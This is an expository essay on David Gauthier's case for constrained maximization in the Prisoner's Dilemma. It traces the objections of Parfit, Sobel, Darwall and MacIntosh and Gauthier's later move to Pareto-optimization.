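Dean's reply shows that Gauthier does not contradict himself when he argues from one standard to the other. But choosing a policy may not always be parametric. Sobel asks what happens if other people's dispositions depend on A's. If B will become a constrained maximizer only if A does, A's choice is not the only thing that can vary. Sobel also remarks that a straightforward maximizer in a Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't need to consider what the other player will do. By Gauthier's definition, that choice looks parametric too, yet the two standards are supposed to differ on it.

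Even if Gauthier could draw the distinction correctly, a straightforward maximizer has no obvious reason to accept it. He started with the view that every rational action maximizes the agent's utility. Dean's reply uses a weaker view that covers only parametric choices, and someone who accepts only the weaker view has already given up the claim that A should defect against B. Dean grants that a more general problem remains. People who follow a theory can do worse by its own measure than they would by following another, but we need a further argument to show that this counts against what the theory implies about particular actions.

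Dean also discusses an objection from MacIntosh. Suppose A had good reason to become a constrained maximizer before he dealt with B. Once B has cooperated, A has got what he wanted from the change and would do better to change back. If standards are open to choice, he seems free to do so. Dean answers that it would be perverse to call a policy the best one for a situation and then call it wrong merely because the situation arose. He has a point if A is choosing a policy for the whole course of his dealings with B, since that policy always included keeping his word after B cooperated. But once B has cooperated, A can compare what remains of each policy, and the straightforward one brings him 1/3 more. Gauthier has to give a straightforward maximizer some reason why A should not make the comparison again at that point.

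Darwall finds a way for Gauthier to avoid the dilemma. On his reading, Gauthier begins with an ideal of the rational person, whose dispositions serve his ends as well as any could, and counts an action as rational if it follows a principle that would guide such a person. Because Gauthier does not start from straightforward maximization, or any other theory about which actions are rational, constrained maximization does not contradict his premises. But Darwall thinks this position is unstable. The person's dispositions are rational because they maximize his utility, and if that is the test for dispositions, it is hard to see why it should not also be the test for actions. It would then be rational for A to become trustworthy but irrational for him to keep his word, as Parfit says.

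Gauthier eventually stopped treating maximizing as the test for actions. Hurley's review of Gauthier's *Rational Deliberation* (2022) discusses late essays in which Gauthier called it a dogma that individual actions are rational only if they maximize. He held that the rational choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the one that leads to an optimal outcome, and argued that both people do better if they are guided by mutual benefit than if each seeks his best response to the other. This is true of the pair, but A can still get 1 by breaking the agreement once his partner has cooperated.

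## What had changed in the argument by 1986?

Most readers know Gauthier's case for keeping agreements from chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement*. He reached the same conclusion there as in "Reason and Maximization", but he now asked which dispositions are rational, and he no longer assumed that people can recognize a cheat.

### From a policy to a disposition

In 1975 Gauthier laid down conditions for rational action and described constrained maximization as a policy that meets them. In his 1983 lecture *The Incompleat Egoist*, he compared an egoist, who always makes the best response to what he expects others to do, with a conditional cooperator, who cooperates if she expects cooperation and defects if she expects defection. As in 1975, the egoist gains by changing, because cooperators who see what he is like will not cooperate with him. Gauthier called the choice of conditional cooperation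 the egoist's "last act as an egoist". He also told his audience that he had been wrong to write, in 1967, that nobody can have a reason from outside morality to be moral.

Gauthier imagined someone who knows that she will face a Prisoner's Dilemma only once in her life, so nobody will treat her better later for having cooperated. Her partner's choice may still depend on what she is disposed to do, if he can see it. His argument therefore differs from the familiar one that honesty earns a good reputation.

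Gauthier extended the argument to military threats in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984). "Maximization Constrained" (1985) is a revised extract from the chapter that appeared in the book a year later.

The book defines a constrained maximizer in two clauses, which Mintoff (1993) quotes in full in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*. Under the first, which concerns terms, she is ready to act on a joint strategy or practice if, supposing everyone acted on it, she would expect at least as much utility as if everyone followed individual strategies, and nearly as much as minimax relative concession would give her. Under the second, which concerns partners, she actually does her part if she expects more utility from doing so than she would get if everyone followed individual strategies.

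The 1986 definition of a constrained maximizer no longer contains the word "agreement", and it requires only that the outcome come close to being optimal. It also includes fairness, which Gauthier had left to "Rational Cooperation" in 1975. An arrangement under which B always lets A exploit him satisfied the 1975 condition on interdependent action. Under the first clause of the 1986 definition, B would reject it, because it gives him 0 and he would get 1/3 if both followed individual strategies.

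Gauthier also changed how a constrained maximizer treats unreliable partners. In 1975 she carried out an agreement only if all the parties expected one another to carry it out. In 1986 she estimates how likely the others are to cooperate, and accepts some risk of being exploited as long as she expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will cooperate, she can expect 0.4 from cooperating. This is more than the 1/3 she would get if both defected, so she cooperates, although she could expect about 0.73 from defecting. If she puts the chance at one half or less, she defects.

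Sobel had complained in 1975 that two people who each cooperate only if they expect the other to may never start cooperating. Mintoff shows that the new definition doesn't remove this difficulty. One could say instead that a constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone she believes to be a constrained maximizer, but that definition is circular. Richmond Campbell proposed that she look for a different sign, such as whether her partner is ready to return cooperation when he moves second. Mintoff replies with the example of a man who is trustworthy but untrusting. He would never betray someone who had already cooperated, but he defects when both must move at once because he fears betrayal. Anyone who relied on Campbell's sign would then cooperate with him and be exploited.

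### Why not just seem trustworthy?

In 1975 Gauthier had compared the two policies briefly. He argued that a constrained maximizer can expect more utility because she has "some probability" of making and carrying out an agreement, while a straightforward maximizer has none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that some probability is not enough if she can misjudge her partners, since her gains from cooperation must then outweigh her losses to people who exploit her.

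Parfit attacked the other half of the comparison, objecting that it would be best of all to appear trustworthy while remaining prudent. Other people would then let A into their agreements, and A could break his word whenever doing so benefited him.

Gauthier's chapter begins with the case in which this is impossible because everyone is transparent. Suppose half the people A meets are constrained maximizers. If A is one too, he gets 2/3 from them and 1/3 from the rest, for an average of 1/2. If he is a straightforward maximizer, he gets 1/3 from everyone. Sobel describes the chapter as a competition between this argument and one that Gauthier rejects, in which A treats the chance that others will cooperate with him as the same whichever kind of maximizer he is. If that chance is one half, he averages 2/3 as a straightforward maximizer and only 1/2 as a constrained one. So A has reason to become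 a constrained maximizer only if other people's cooperation depends on which kind he is.

Gauthier's answer to Parfit was that people are translucent. Others can detect a person's disposition better than by chance, but not with certainty, so a pretender will sometimes fail and lose the agreement. We can calculate from the payoffs how often he must fail.

Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate when they meet, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one. All other meetings end in mutual defection, which gives each person a payoff of 1/3.

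If A is a constrained maximizer, he gains an extra 1/3 each time he cooperates with another, which happens with probability rp. He loses 1/3 each time someone exploits him, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. His expected utility is therefore

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

If A is a straightforward maximizer, he gains an extra 2/3 each time he exploits someone, which happens with probability rq. His expected utility is

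1/3 + 2rq/3.

The first is greater when rp is greater than (1 + r)q, or in other words when

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, A does better as one of them only if p is more than three times q. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, he expects a utility of 0.43 as a constrained maximizer and 0.40 as a straightforward one. If q rises to 0.3, he expects 0.42 as a constrained maximizer and 0.43 as a straightforward one, so Parfit's pretender does better.

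To see what this requires of people, suppose that constrained maximizers recognize each other and spot cheats with the same accuracy, p, and that their error rate is q.

| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 25% | 5 | 83% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% |

Judging others better than chance is not enough. Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, people must judge each other correctly about two times in three, and the first few constrained maximizers in a population of cheats must be almost infallible. In the 1983 lecture Gauthier had said that people's ability to detect one another's dispositions, and the number of cooperators among them, are empirical matters. He expected cooperators to get better at recognizing one another and at making themselves known. But cheats have just as much reason to get better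 at hiding, and Gauthier gave no argument that detection would improve faster than concealment. He admitted that pretence could sometimes be the rational policy, though he thought the strain of keeping it up might outweigh the benefits.

Parfit reports that Gauthier later gave up the claim that we cannot deceive others. Gauthier suggested instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh what we lose by keeping promises we could have broken undetected. Parfit asks what those benefits are if an insincere promise would have worked equally well. Peace of mind may be one, but it seems too small a benefit for Gauthier's purpose. Gauthier's distinctive argument depends on at least some people being bad liars, and it gives a good liar no reason to reform.

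### From rational dispositions to rational acts

Even if A has good reason to become a constrained maximizer, Gauthier must still show that A acts rationally when he keeps his word and takes 2/3 instead of 1. In 1975 Gauthier had A choose a new standard of rationality and then act on it. In 1986 he called the choice of a disposition a mere "heuristic device" and applied the test of maximizing to dispositions. By this test, a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect his choices to yield at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition. A fully rational person's choices are rational because they come from a rational disposition.

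Darwall calls this the Inheritance Principle. Gauthier restricted it to people who reason perfectly. A wishful thinker, for example, may do well to follow a rule that discounts his own hopes, but he needs the rule only because he reasons badly, so when it leads him to the wrong choice, that choice isn't rational.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks what a disposition is supposed to be. If it is a mechanism that makes an agent cooperate whatever he prefers at the time, his cooperation isn't voluntary. If it is a new preference for cooperating with people like himself, his cooperation isn't constrained. Gauthier wanted cooperation to be both voluntary and constrained. MacIntosh thinks he should have settled for the new preference.

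The principle also applies to threats. Suppose a country can best avoid a nuclear attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, but the attack comes anyway. Retaliating would now kill many people and deter nobody. Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it was rational to adopt the policy, it is rational to carry it out. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that the intention could be rational but denied that this made retaliation rational. Gauthier replied that one cannot consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. A fully rational person, he said, assesses his policies first and then acts as they require.

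Parfit answers that the policy requires only the intention to retaliate. If the policy succeeds, there is no retaliation, and if it fails, retaliating doesn't help it succeed. Mintoff adds a reply from Gregory Kavka, who accepted that people do better with plans than by deciding case by case, but thought a rational person reconsiders a plan when the stakes are high and the plan can no longer achieve the purpose he adopted it for.

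In Parfit's own example, two transparent people, A and B, are on a desert island. B has become a threat-fulfiller and regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to make A his slave. A can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, B threatens to blow them both up unless A gives him a coconut. It was rational for A to acquire this disposition, so on Gauthier's view it is rational for him to keep the coconut and die. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier wrote "We are unmoved" and accepted this conclusion.

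Gauthier later changed his mind. In a reply to Parfit, he held that it is rational to act on a disposition only while one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Acting on his disposition would now kill A, so he may rationally hand over the coconut. Parfit then altered the example. Being a threat-ignorer had earlier saved A's life, and rescuers have just landed, so A will soon be free if he gives in. A has gained more from his disposition than he will lose by it, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still let B blow him up.

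Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is in one's interest. Parfit thinks Gauthier seemed to accept this when discussing another case. But his defence of promises would then fail. Being trustworthy helps A while he is negotiating with B. Once B has cooperated, A would do better to stop being trustworthy for long enough to defect, if he could do so in secret and had no other agreement to negotiate.

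In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier tried to defend keeping promises without also defending carrying out failed threats. MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2022) explains that the new test compares carrying out a commitment with never having made it. If A keeps his word after B has cooperated, he gets 2/3 instead of the 1/3 he would have had without the agreement, so he should keep it. If a country retaliates after its threat has failed, it ends up worse off than if it had never made the threat, so it should not retaliate. Gauthier's "prudent but trustworthy" man had made the same comparison in 1967.

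Under the new test, A can benefit from fewer commitments. Suppose B will cooperate first with 80% probability, but only if A commits to cooperating second whatever B has done. A's expected payoff is then about 0.53, well above 1/3. But if B defects, A must still cooperate and will get 0. In that case he would have done better not to commit, so under the 1994 test he cannot rationally commit. MacIntosh also argues that the new theory, like the old one, gives A reason to change back once B has cooperated.

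Darwall helps explain why Gauthier and Parfit disagreed about the island case by comparing them to two kinds of moral philosopher. Some consequentialists start with good outcomes and judge both actions and character by them, so they can accept that a good person will sometimes do the wrong thing. Kant, as Darwall reads him, starts with the good person and derives right action from the principles that could guide such a person. Parfit's defence of self-interest is of the first kind. He starts with the aim that A's life should go as well as possible, which lets him approve of A's becoming a threat-ignorer but condemn A's refusal of the coconut. Gauthier's 1986 position is of the second kind. He denied that there is any fact about which action is rational apart from what a fully rational person would be disposed to choose.

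So Gauthier regarded Parfit's intended counterexample as a consequence of the theory. His later retreats are hard to explain on that view. If rational action depends only on a rational person's dispositions, it shouldn't matter that A's disposition has turned out badly. Gauthier let it matter because his ideal of the rational person rested on the person's own utility, which is the weakness Darwall had found in that ideal.

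### From maximizing to optimizing

According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier stopped defending the 1986 version of his theory in 1993. He came to think that the Foole's challenge should have been modeled as an assurance game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. In an assurance game, each person prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, and the difficulty is to plan and to trust.

In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), written for the anniversary of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier replaced constrained maximization with Pareto-optimization, which is also central to the later essays in *Rational Deliberation* (2022). As Hurley describes the new principle, rational people should follow strategies that together produce an outcome Pareto-superior to the one they would reach if each made his best reply to the others. One outcome is Pareto-superior to another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

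Under the 1975 condition on interdependent action, the rationality of each person's action also depended on the combination of actions it belonged to, and both principles rule out mutual defection. But the 1975 condition allowed the other three outcomes in the table, including the one in which A breaks an agreement that B has kept. The later principle allows only mutual cooperation, because a person who is exploited gets 0, less than the 1/3 he would get from mutual defection. The Foole's breach is therefore irrational under the principle itself, without a separate rule of fairness. Gauthier still needed such a rule for cases where several outcomes would be better for everyone than mutual defection, and he kept the proportional rule he had proposed in 1974.

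The two principles also differ in scope and support. In 1975 optimality governed only people acting on an agreement, and maximizing remained correct for everyone else. Gauthier therefore had to show a maximizer that he would gain by accepting the constraint. In the late essays he treated individual benefit as one source of reasons among several, and compared morality with friendship. He thought that a person who looks only to his own benefit cannot be a true friend and so misses the benefits of friendship, and that such a person misses the benefits of cooperation in the same way. The comparison works if B can tell why A cooperates. If B can't, A can still get 1 by pretending, so Gauthier again needs people to be translucent.
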